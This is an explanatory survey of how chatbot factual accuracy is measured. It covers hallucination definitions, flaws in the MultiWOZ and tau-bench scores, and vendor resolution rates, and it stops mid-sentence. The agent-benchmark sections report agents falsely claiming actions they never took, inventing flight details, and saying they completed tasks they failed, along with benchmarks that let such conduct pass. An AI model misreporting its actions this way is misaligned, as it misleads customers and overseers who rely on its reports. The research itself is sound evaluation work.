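# Measuring the factual accuracy of generative conversational systems

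## What it means for a chatbot's answer to be accurate

A chatbot's answer is accurate if the factual statements in it are true. To measure accuracy, an evaluator picks out those statements, compares each one with a trusted record, and counts the ones that are wrong. For decades few developers of conversational software had to do this, because a person wrote the sentences in advance and the software only filled in details such as a time or a price. Many chatbots now run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. These models write a new reply each time, so a reply can contain statements that nobody at the company behind the chatbot wrote or checked.

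### Task-oriented and generative systems

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user complete one defined task, such as booking a train. The standard design goes back to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe it as the dominant industrial pattern for more than thirty years. The software classifies the user's message by its intent, or goal, and extracts the details the task requires, known as slots. A request for morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday has the intent "show flights" and slots for origin, destination, day and time. If a slot is empty, the system asks the user for that detail. Once all the slots are full, it queries a database and puts the result into a hand-written template.

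A false statement can enter at any of these steps. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a user asks for an appointment at 10:30 and the system records 11:30, so any confirmation it sends will be wrong. The system may also misread the user's intent and correctly answer a different question, or use an outdated database or template. But an engineer can inspect each of these places, and some of them are covered by the usual scores for such systems, which count filled slots and completed tasks.

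In a generative conversational system, a language model composes both the wording and the content of the reply. According to *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), developers could replace the earlier chain of separate modules with a single neural network once models such as GPT-2 and T5 appeared. Customer service moved more slowly, and *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies there still often relied on predefined replies, but notes a shift towards generated ones. Mixed designs are also common. The test framework *clem:todd* (2025) includes both a single language model that sends requests to a booking database and a classical pipeline in which a language model performs every step.

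Errors can enter generated text in several ways. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) list the main ones in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for language models. The training text may lack a fact, so the model invents one. The training text or the user's input may contradict itself. The model may also garble correct material. Connecting the model to a database or document store helps with missing facts, but the model can still make errors when it interprets and rewords what it retrieves.

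### Truth and support

In a hypothetical case, a passenger asks a rail company's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable after departure. The chatbot thanks the passenger for the question and says that the ticket is refundable within 90 days, but the company's rules do not allow refunds after departure.

A task-oriented bot would have a fixed reply for this type of question and would give a wrong answer only if it misclassified the question or if nobody had updated the reply. A generative bot could have produced "90 days" for several reasons. Its training text may include other rail companies' policies. It may have used an old version of the company's rules, or the current version, in which 90 days is the deadline for claiming compensation for delays. The passenger gets the same wrong answer in each case, but an evaluator who compares the answer with the document the bot used will reach different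 verdicts.

The field therefore separates two properties of a claim, a claim being one statement that a checker can judge true or false by itself. Factuality is whether the claim is true of the world. Groundedness, which some papers call faithfulness, is whether a given source supports it. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | The supplied document supports the claim | The supplied document does not support the claim |
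|---|---|---|
| **True** | The bot has the current rules and answers: "No refunds after departure." | The bot has only a page about luggage and answers: "No refunds after departure." |
| **False** | The bot has last year's rules, which allowed refunds for 90 days, and answers: "Yes, within 90 days." | The bot has the current rules and answers: "Yes, within 90 days." |

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) was an early study to document claims that are true but unsupported. Trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for content that the article did not support. One system added the year "2016" to a summary about a London mayoral election, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. Such correct additions were rare. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported content, and over 90%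 of the material that systems had added from outside the article was wrong. For those systems, lack of support was a good sign that a claim was false. The 90% figure cannot be assumed to hold for current chatbots, because it comes from summarisers that are several generations old and had far less correct knowledge to draw on.

False but supported claims are the greater worry for a company whose rules change, because a bot that repeats last year's refund rules from an old document would earn a perfect groundedness score. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed, and gave models the outdated version. The old document flipped 30% of answers from Llama models and 37% from Qwen models, two families with downloadable weights, even when the prompt did not ask the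 model to trust it. When the prompt explicitly told the model to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Dating the document helped only modestly, but stating when the old rule had ceased to apply almost eliminated the problem in the larger models. Search tools often supply such documents. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, retrieval models returned outdated material at hit rates above 50%.

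### Competing definitions of hallucination

Most published error rates for chatbots are called "hallucination rates", but researchers disagree about what a hallucination is. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers also defined it by comparison with a source. Maynez and colleagues count any passage that the source document does not support as a hallucination, and they call it a "factual hallucination" if it is true.

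Once models began to answer questions without a source document, many writers defined hallucination by comparing the answer with facts about the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "plausible but false or misleading response", and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses, using "factuality hallucination" for conflicts with the facts and "faithfulness hallucination" for conflicts with the source.

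Bang and colleagues want to define hallucination separately from factuality, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 is asked after the 2024 Paris games which city last hosted the Summer Olympics and answers "Tokyo", it is wrong but has not hallucinated. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, although the games did take place there. They make this distinction for a practical reason, which is that a model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing more, whereas access to newer documents can correct its facts.

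Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, also define hallucination purely as a lack of groundedness, but note that consistency with training data is hard to test in practice. Their test requires the model to cite sources, which a checker can then read. In the mathematical framework that *Innovation* (2026) builds on, a fact is whatever belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates exactly when it can produce statements absent from Wikipedia, whether or not they are true.

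Whether the rail bot has hallucinated depends on the definition. If it repeats "90 days" from last year's rules, it has hallucinated under the definitions in the dictionary and *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but not under those of Maynez, Bang or Fan and their colleagues. If it has only the luggage page and correctly answers "no refunds", it has hallucinated under Maynez and colleagues' definition but not under the dictionary's. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% would measure, which can't be answered without a stated definition. Factuality is what matters to the passenger and to anyone who has to decide whether customers receive correct information. Groundedness is useful mainly for finding out where an error came from, or as a substitute for factuality when the source is known to be right and current.

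### The standard of truth and its date

Even checking whether a claim is "true of the world" requires a reference to consult. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state its reference world (the facts that count as true), the part of that world available to the model, and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this as an error, while one who studies general question answering might not. Once the evaluation has stated the reference world, the model's access to it and the conflict policy, a checker can label each claim true, false or unknown. An answer counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false, but an unknown claim should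 not automatically count as an error.

The natural reference for the refund question is the company's current rules. But the help page may contradict the formal conditions of carriage, or national law may grant a refund that the company's rules deny. The evaluator needs a policy on which source takes precedence before grading starts, or two graders will mark the same answer differently, each with a defensible reason. Liu and colleagues concede that such policies can be subjective, and that open-ended questions have no single complete reference. They recommend a bounded, versioned source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines.

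The version of an answer key matters because correct answers change over time. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took five widely used sets of test questions, picked out those whose answers change with time, and looked up the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. One set from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Depending on the model and the question set, the old key marked a model's current answer wrong on about 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These percentages are approximate because the current answers came from an automated search, which was about 90% accurate in a manual check of 105 answers. A rail company that grades old transcripts needs the rules that applied on the day of each answer, rather than the current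 ones.

### Units, severity and omissions

An error rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. The claim-level error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by the number of claims checked. The response-level error rate is the number of answers with at least one wrong claim divided by the number of answers. Suppose the rail bot gives ten answers in four conversations, each answer makes five claims, and five of the fifty claims are wrong. The result depends on where those five fall:

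| Share with an error | One wrong claim in each of five answers, spread over all four conversations | All five wrong claims in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 of 50 = 10% | 5 of 50 = 10% |
| Answers | 5 of 10 = 50% | 1 of 10 = 10% |
| Conversations | 4 of 4 = 100% | 1 of 4 = 25% |

The same transcripts can thus yield a reported error rate of 10% or 100%. The answer-level rate also depends on length. If every claim had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, an answer with *n* claims would contain an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for *p* = 10% is about 41% at five claims and 65% at ten. Padding an answer with safe, true remarks lowers the claim-level rate without making the passenger any better informed.

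Published figures show the effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, gives both kinds of rate for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The values appear in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
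|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o when accuracy is measured by claim, but worse when it is measured by answer. The gaps are small and may be noise, but o3 also made more claims per answer and so had more chances to include an incorrect one. The answer-level figure also ignores minor errors, while the claim-level figure includes them. OpenAI's later reports, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), count answers with any factual error and use prompts chosen for their difficulty. The three documents therefore report different quantities, and their figures can't be compared to show a trend.

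Evaluators also need a written rule for severity. If the rail bot's reply contains the false refund promise and four true remarks about opening hours and ticket types, its claim-level error rate is 20%, yet the one thing the passenger asked about is wrong. An evaluator might define a major error as one that could make a passenger lose money or miss a journey, and report such errors separately. It is also useful to report results separately for high-stakes topics, because a pooled figure can hide differences between topics. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Luna's factual error rate was over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but only about 30% lower on its two other sets of prompts.

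None of these counts measures what an answer leaves out. Suppose the passenger asks about refunds in general and the bot replies that tickets are refundable before departure, without adding that the cheapest fares are excluded. Every claim in the reply may be true under the rules for ordinary tickets, but a passenger with a cheap ticket will still draw a false conclusion. The dictionary's word "misleading" covers this case, but it would not count as an error under a definition that requires a false claim in the text. Evaluators can catch such omissions by listing in advance the facts that a correct answer must include. Fan and colleagues describe an earlier test, KnowMT-Bench, that checks for "must-have" facts in this way. Experts have to spend time on the list for every question. An abstention, such as "I don't know", also contains no false claim and needs a score of its own.

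## What intent, slot and goal-completion scores leave unchecked

Developers had scores for task-oriented dialogue systems long before chatbots composed their own answers. Most of these scores measure how well a system understands the user or whether it completes the task. Few depend on whether the system's statements are true, so a chatbot can get a perfect score while misinforming the user.

### The standard scores

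*How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists a score for each stage of the traditional pipeline: intent accuracy for understanding the message, slot accuracy for keeping track of the details, task success for choosing the next action, and BLEU, a word-overlap score, for the wording of the reply.

Adding one turn to the rail refund conversation shows what these scores cover. The passenger asks whether a refund is possible after departure, the bot asks what kind of ticket it is, and the passenger says it is a standard single. The bot then gives its false answer of 90 days.

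| Score | Formula | Refund conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Intent accuracy | messages with the correct intent ÷ all user messages | 2 of 2 |
| Slot recall (*R*) | details extracted correctly ÷ required details the user gave | 2 of 2 ("after departure", "standard single") |
| Slot precision (*P*) | details extracted correctly ÷ all details extracted | 2 of 2 |
| Slot F1 | 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*) | 1 |
| Joint goal accuracy | turns at which the full set of recorded details is right ÷ all turns | 2 of 2 |
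| Inform rate | conversations in which the last item offered meets the user's constraints ÷ all conversations | 1 of 1 (the bot found the record for a standard single) |
| Success rate | conversations that pass Inform and in which the system also gives every requested detail ÷ all conversations | 1 of 1 (the bot gave a refund deadline) |
| Goal completion | conversations recorded as done ÷ all conversations | 1 of 1 |

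The conversation gets 100% on every line. The first five scores compare the system's interpretation of the passenger's messages with the correct one and don't use the bot's answer. The Inform rate depends on which ticket record the bot selected. The Success rate depends on the answer, but in its usual form it requires only that the answer include some deadline, correct or not. Goal completion depends on how the company records the end of a conversation, a weakness it shares with business resolution rates.

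Some of these scores are strict in other respects. If a system records the wrong departure time at the third turn of a ten-turn booking and never corrects it, its joint goal accuracy is 20%, even if it classified the intent of all ten messages correctly. Researchers also compute scores with the same name in different ways. Braggaar and colleagues reviewed 122 evaluation studies and found that they measured a wide variety of qualities, used a wide variety of methods, and did not always report those methods clearly.

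### How MultiWOZ gives credit for a placeholder

The Inform and Success rates in the table are those of MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of about 10,000 written conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and other services in Cambridge. Crowd workers wrote both sides, one as a user with an assigned goal and the other as the information service. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) examined how researchers score systems on MultiWOZ in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*.

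All the standard scores for replies use text with placeholders in place of the values. "The postcode is cb21db" becomes "The postcode is [postcode]". Whenever a reply contains a placeholder for a venue name or train number, a script searches the database with the constraints recorded so far and stores the matching entries. At the end, the conversation passes Inform if the stored entries fit the user's goal, and passes Success if the replies also contain a placeholder for each detail the user requested.

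Nekvinda and Dušek work through one dialogue in which the user wants a cheap Chinese restaurant, its address and its postcode. Four restaurants in the database qualify. The system under test is UBAR, built on the language model GPT-2. Its first reply gives the number of restaurants and asks about the area, so it earns no credit. The user then asks for a booking and the address, and UBAR replies, "okay, i have booked NAME, which is located at ADDRESS". The recorded constraints are now Chinese, cheap and central, and the evaluation script stores the three restaurants that match. UBAR's next reply gives a placeholder for the postcode. The conversation passes Inform because all three stored restaurants are among the four that fit the goal, and it passes Success because placeholders for both requested details have also appeared.

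The script does not show which of the three restaurants NAME stands for. The human operator in the original conversation recommended Charlie Chan and gave its postcode, cb21db. If UBAR had shown a user the postcode cb30af, which belongs to a gallery elsewhere in the dataset, its score would have been the same. UBAR also announced a booking before the user had given a day, a time or the number of people. The human operator asked for all three at that point. A booking was not part of the scored goal, so UBAR's announcement did not lower its score.

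A live user might have objected, but the user's messages in this test come from the original recording. Li and colleagues point out that such tests hide errors because each new turn follows the human operator's earlier replies, not the system's own.

Errors can also occur in the words around the placeholders. Nekvinda and Dušek print the replies of 13 systems to a user who asks about Cambridge University's botanic gardens. One system describes the gardens as a nightclub and two describe them as a museum. Two say entry is free, while another gives a price of 4 pounds. This wording does not affect the Inform or Success scores.

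The Success rate can be higher for a system that gives details nobody requested. LAVA, one of the 13 systems, answered a request for an expensive central restaurant with a name, address, postcode and phone number. It had the highest Success rate of all, 93.5%, compared with 90.9% for the human operators' own replies. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) uses an alternative, Inform F1, which lowers the score of a system that lists every attribute. Inform F1 still measures which kinds of detail the system gave, not whether the values were right.

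### Why placeholders were once a reasonable choice

A template system takes its values from the database, so it chooses only which entry to use and, as Takanobu and colleagues describe, which kind of detail to give. If the entry is right and the software copies the correct field, "[postcode]" always becomes the correct postcode. An evaluator who checks the entry and the placeholder has therefore checked nearly everything that can vary. Placeholders also let a system handle restaurants absent from its training data.

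This defence depends on putting the values back into the generated sentences, which many research systems did not do. Nekvinda and Dušek had the source code of 12 systems and found scripts for this step in only four. For the other eight, the benchmark scored sentences that still had placeholders where a user would need the values.

A language model that writes freely removes the guarantee, since it produces the postcode itself and can miscopy or invent it. Researchers kept the scoring method anyway. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested ChatGPT and four other models on MultiWOZ and instructed them to write placeholders, partly to compute the Success rate and compare it with earlier work. They read about 20 dialogues per model that had failed the Success test and found replies unsupported by the context, such as offers of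 venues missing from the database, in roughly 10–20% of them. Because they sampled only failed dialogues, this figure doesn't measure how often passing dialogues contained inventions.

Hudeček and Dušek also had six annotators talk to the two strongest models. ChatGPT succeeded in 76% of 25 conversations, far better than its automatic scores suggested. The annotators reported how many parts of the task succeeded, how many clarifications they needed, and whether the system had captured the information correctly, but they weren't asked directly whether what the model told them was true.

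### Comparing actual values

Another score, entity F1, puts the real values back into the comparison. The evaluator lists the names, times, prices and other database values in the system's reply (*G*) and in a human reference reply (*H*), and counts the values they share:

precision = |*G* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*G*|, recall = |*G* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*H*|

F1 combines the two as it does for slots. A wrong postcode now lowers the score, which fixes the most obvious flaw in the placeholder method.

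Entity F1 only partly fixes the problem because it checks which values a reply contains and ignores what the reply says about them. Suppose the reference reply to the rail passenger is "No, but you can claim compensation for a delay within 90 days", and the bot writes "Yes, you can claim a refund within 90 days". The only value in either reply is "90 days", so entity F1 is a perfect 1. A reply that swaps a train's departure and arrival times also scores 1. False statements that contain no listed value, such as "cheap tickets are refundable too", don't affect the score.

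Entity F1 also penalizes correct answers that differ from the reference. In the MultiWOZ dialogue above, a system could recommend another of the four suitable restaurants, give its true address and postcode, and score zero. Evaluators can avoid this by checking each value against the database entry for the venue the system named. They must then work out which claim each value belongs to, which means checking claims rather than comparing replies with the reference.

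### Overlap with human replies

BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation, compares the wording of a reply with a human one:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the reply's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and *b* lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "Your ticket is refundable until departure". The false reply "Your ticket is refundable within 90 days" shares four of its seven words, three of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is about 0.41. The true reply "You can get your money back before the train leaves" shares only the word "your" and scores 0.

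Researchers use BLEU on MultiWOZ to measure fluency, but Nekvinda and Dušek doubt that it suits even that purpose. The benchmark has one reference per reply, although a conversation usually allows many good replies. Li and colleagues cite evidence that overlap scores need at least four references to be reliable. More references would help with paraphrases, but a false reply could still share most of its words with a true one. BLEU is also computed on text where placeholders replace values such as postcodes, so a wrong postcode would not affect the score.

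Human replies are not a reliable standard of truth either. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets in which people chat about a topic with a text about it in front of them: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Two linguists labelled samples of the human-written replies by whether the text supported them. For Wizard of Wikipedia, trusted crowd workers labelled another 4,000 replies.

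The linguists found unsupported content in 62% of the 200 Wizard of Wikipedia replies they read. About two thirds of those replies also contained supported content. The rates for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat were 66.5% and 63.9%, and the crowd workers' rate for Wizard of Wikipedia was 74.4%. Dziri and colleagues, like Maynez and colleagues, count true but unsupported statements, so these rates do not measure falsehood. Opinions and personal experiences made up more than half of the unsupported content in each dataset. Many human replies therefore cannot serve as evidence of what the source text says, which is why the later dataset FaithDial contains such replies rewritten to fit their sources.

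Models trained on the datasets mostly did worse. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2 produced unsupported content in 81.2% of replies. CTRL, a system designed to stay close to the source, reduced the rate to 36%. But 42% of its replies were "uncooperative", meaning the source supported them but they did not fit the conversation, often because CTRL had copied a large piece of the text.

### Agents and the final state of the database

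Newer benchmarks test agents, language models that can call software tools to change a booking or issue a refund. In tau-bench, from 2024, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop and must follow a written company policy. A task counts as a success if the database ends in the correct state and the agent's messages contain every piece of text that the task requires. Many tasks require no text, so success on them depends only on the database.

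*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values tau-bench's comparison of database states because it is deterministic and leaves no room for a grader's opinion. An agent that was supposed to change a booking cannot pass by merely claiming that it did. Yet the same paper lists incorrect information among the realistic failures in tau-bench conversations, and the comparison covers such a failure only if it affects the database or a required piece of text.

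*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit by Zhu and colleagues, demonstrates the gap with an agent that does nothing. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The correct final state is an unchanged database and the task requires no text from the agent, so an agent that immediately ends the conversation passes. The do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent that output all the data scored 40% and 9.6%.

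By the same rule, an agent could tell this customer that the refund was on its way, make no change to the database, and pass. The rail bot's false promise would also pass in a task of this kind. The 38% is the share of airline tasks that an agent can pass without doing any work, not an estimate of how often real agents lie or stay silent.

The successor, tau²-bench, adds checks on what the agent says. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports separate rates for the database state, the essential information the agent conveyed and the expected actions it carried out. But the required text can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-using agents, describes a customer who cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent correctly reported $708 for the two remaining flights, which cost $402 and $306, but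 failed because the benchmark required the text "1628".

Benchmark designers can replace fixed text with assertions in ordinary language about what the agent should do, as in tau³-bench. In a separate 2026 audit that shares the main title *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, three language models judged how well these assertions matched the task descriptions. Their average score was 1.00 for airline tasks but 0.83 for shop tasks. The evaluator in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) checks assertions on only seven tasks because the others have none. An assertion that the agent must mention a fee also does not cover a false remark about baggage two messages later.

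### Successful tasks with false statements

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much the tau-bench score misses. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task and had GPT-5 grade the full records on six tests. Four tested integrity: statements about policy had to match the written policy, reported data had to match what the tools returned, claims about actions had to match the actions taken, and the actions had to obey the policy. The other two covered the user's stated wishes and direct questions. Each test was scored 1 or 0, and all six scores were multiplied by the original success score, so failing any one test turned a success into a failure.

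| Model | Shop: original success | Shop: success after the six tests | Airline: original success | Airline: success after the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes contained at least one violation. On the shop tasks, Mistral ranked above Kimi under the original score but below it under the stricter one.

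Cao and colleagues found that misstatements about policy, data or the agent's own actions made up about 54% of the violations in successful airline tasks for GPT-5, 67% for Kimi and 69% for Mistral. Mistral miscalculated refunds and made up flight details. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers that it would carry out an action and then never called the tool. These tests measure groundedness, but in a simulated company the supplied policy and database also define what is true.

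The evidence for these violations is fairly strong. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the grader had rejected and confirmed 94–95% of the rejections. The mistaken ones included harmless wording differences, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". They did not check the conversations that the grader had passed, so they could not estimate how many violations it missed. The strict rule also counts a small slip the same as a false refund promise. The 27–78% range is therefore a poor guide to how many customers would be harmed, but it does show that task success is a weak guarantee of honest or accurate answers.

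*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines the failures instead. Of 9,876 tau²-bench conversations, 1,730 ended in the wrong state. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the shop failures, the agent's last message claimed that it had completed the task. The share was 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also check and change things. The task score marks all these conversations as failures because the database is wrong, but an agent that admits it failed gets the same zero as one that claims success, even though a false claim can leave a customer waiting for a refund that nobody has issued. Advani treats conversations with a correct final state as true successes by construction, but the findings of Cao and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption.

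One remedy is to report accuracy as its own score. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, uses a language model to grade faithfulness separately from task completion. An agent that finishes the task but invents a policy or misstates a fee gets a low faithfulness score. Evaluators can then see whether agents that complete more tasks are also less truthful.

### True statements in the wrong procedure

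A chatbot can also fail the user without making a false statement, and checking each claim separately would not reveal the failure. For example, a rail bot might accurately describe the refund rules to a passenger who asked to change seats, or confirm the passenger's name five times without ever getting to the booking.

Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this failure "procedural hallucination" and built a benchmark to measure it. They started from STAR, a collection of human role-play conversations that includes each participant's instructions and a chart of the correct steps. Two copies of the language model Gemma4-31B played the user and the assistant, producing 2,134 conversations in which the assistant was told to follow the chart.

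Burdisso and colleagues then replayed each conversation with the same random seed, so that its opening stayed the same apart from minor rewording. At a chosen turn they gave the assistant a hidden instruction to depart from the procedure. For a conversation with *T* assistant turns, the four departure points are *t*ₖ = 1 + round((*k* − 1) × *T*/4), for *k* from 1 to 4. With 12 turns, these are turns 1, 4, 7 and 10. The instructions were of four types, which the paper illustrates with a user who wants to view an apartment:

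| Type of departure | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong workflow | follows the steps of a different task | starts a new apartment search |
| Wrong choice of steps | skips, repeats or reorders steps | announces a booking before asking which apartment |
| Replaced goal | pursues another aim | promotes co-living |
| Conflicting constraint | keeps the goal but adds a competing demand | asks the user to confirm every detail |

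Four types at four departure points give 16 altered versions of each conversation, and 36,278 conversations in all, across 24 tasks.

Thirty volunteers checked 428 of the conversations, from five tasks. They first rated how well the assistant followed the steps, from 0 to 100, without knowing whether the conversation had been altered. For the first three types of departure, the average rating rose from 14 for the earliest departures to 58 for the latest, compared with 94 for unaltered conversations. Ratings for conflicting constraints varied less with timing, from 59 to 70.

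The volunteers then read a description of the hidden instruction and said whether the assistant had carried it out. They confirmed that it had in 91% of altered conversations. To test whether people would agree with any description, Burdisso and colleagues also showed them false ones. The volunteers accepted these in 8% of unaltered conversations but 45% of altered ones. Evidently, people could tell that something had gone wrong more easily than they could identify the problem. They identified the exact turn where the departure began in 67% of confirmed cases, and came within one turn in 77%.

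The study shows that the departures are real and visible, but the volunteers did not check whether the assistant's statements were true. Some of the altered conversations probably contain falsehoods. An assistant that says "Your viewing is booked!" before the user has said which apartment they want has skipped a step and very likely made a false claim. One language model generated all the conversations under deliberate instructions, so they don't show how often deployed chatbots go wrong in this way.

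Automatic detectors locate the first wrong turn better when they have some record of the correct procedure. Language models that saw only the finished conversation missed it by 4.5 to 6.5 turns on average. When the models also had the chart of steps, the most precise one, Llama-3.3-70B, came within 1.8 turns but raised false alarms on 21% of the correct conversations. Simple statistical detectors that learned the usual order of steps from correct conversations came within about two turns, with false alarms on 12–16%.

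## Why user ratings and resolution rates miss false answers

A company that runs a customer-service chatbot usually judges it by what customers do and say. Lock Lee, in *Why Generative AI Chatbots Need a New Playbook for Analytics*, reports that most chatbot dashboards count sessions, unrecognised requests and transfers to human staff, but don't measure the quality of the answers. Lock Lee's firm has an interest in this claim because it sells analytics for generative chatbots, but the documentation of two large vendors supports it. These measures reflect a false answer only if the customer notices it, and customers usually ask because they don't know the right answer.

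### The scores companies watch

Five kinds of score are common. The last column of the table applies each one to the rail passenger who is wrongly told that a ticket is refundable within 90 days of departure, believes it and leaves the conversation.

| Score | Usual formula | The passenger who believes "90 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | conversations that no human agent joined ÷ all conversations | contained |
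| Resolution | conversations that meet the vendor's definition of "resolved" ÷ all conversations | resolved, under the definitions below |
| Satisfaction | ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 ÷ all ratings | probably a high rating |
| Thumbs up | thumbs up ÷ all thumbs | probably a thumbs up |
| Preference | votes for an answer ÷ votes in which it competed | may well beat "No refunds after departure" |

An accurate bot could get lower user ratings and resolution rates than a less accurate one. If it correctly tells a passenger that no refund is available, the passenger may demand a human agent or give the answer a thumbs down.

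Preference votes are best known from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. A common way to turn such votes into a ranking is to give each model a strength, *a* or *b*, and choose the strengths that best fit this formula:

probability that model A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If model A's strength exceeds model B's by 1, A should win about 73% of the votes. An answer's accuracy affects the ranking only through how people vote, so a false answer that voters prefer raises a model's rank as much as a true one.

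### What vendors count as a resolution

Intercom sells a customer-service bot called Fin and charges $0.99 per resolution. It counts a "confirmed" resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, and an "assumed" resolution if the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance" after that answer.

If Fin had told the rail passenger "90 days" and the passenger had replied "OK, thanks", Intercom would have recorded a confirmed resolution. If the passenger had just closed the window, it would have recorded an assumed one. Neither result depends on whether the refund exists. Intercom also says it bills for a frustrated customer who leaves without asking for more help, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a human.

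The definition's one safeguard is that Intercom deducts the resolution if the passenger returns to the same conversation after the rail company has refused the refund, even in a later billing period. The rule doesn't mention passengers who phone or email instead. In August 2026 a user of Intercom's forum asked how other companies handle this (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, 2026).

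By contrast, Intercom doesn't count a resolution when Fin replies that it has no answer and a human steps in. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer leaves, Intercom records the conversation as abandoned. A bot that guesses "90 days" can therefore have a higher resolution rate than one that replies that it has no answer, and a company comparing the two by that rate would choose the bot that guesses.

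Zendesk, another large vendor, adds a check by a language model. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a conversation with one of its standard messaging bots counts as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation has found the reply "relevant". For its more advanced bots, a language model evaluates whether the bot satisfactorily resolved the request. For messaging, this evaluation runs two hours after the first message by default.

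The false refund promise could pass both checks because it is relevant and looks like a complete answer. Zendesk doesn't describe checking answers against the company's actual rules, and a model that sees only the conversation can't detect that the 90 days are wrong. Two hours later, the passenger may not have applied for the refund yet. If the passenger later complains through another channel, Zendesk treats that as a separate interaction.

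Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a marketing page, points out that vendors have a conflict of interest when their own AI decides which conversations they can bill for. It recommends adding a measure of customer experience, but its suggested measure, the CX Score, is also a rating by the vendor's AI.

Resolution rates can even hide the source of an error. In *Fin AI Agent reporting*, Sher advises companies to keep their most-used help pages accurate, and to suspect a page if Fin uses it in many conversations but resolves few of them. This would help a company find a confusing page, but a clearly written page with outdated refund rules could still have a high resolution rate, because customers understand the answer and leave.

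### From sensible replies to grounded ones

Chatbots for open conversation have no task to complete, so their developers relied on human ratings from the start. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana and colleagues at Google asked crowd workers two questions about each reply from a chatbot called Meena: whether it made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If a user says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible, while a remark about Roger Federer is also specific. The combined score is the Sensibleness and Specificity Average:

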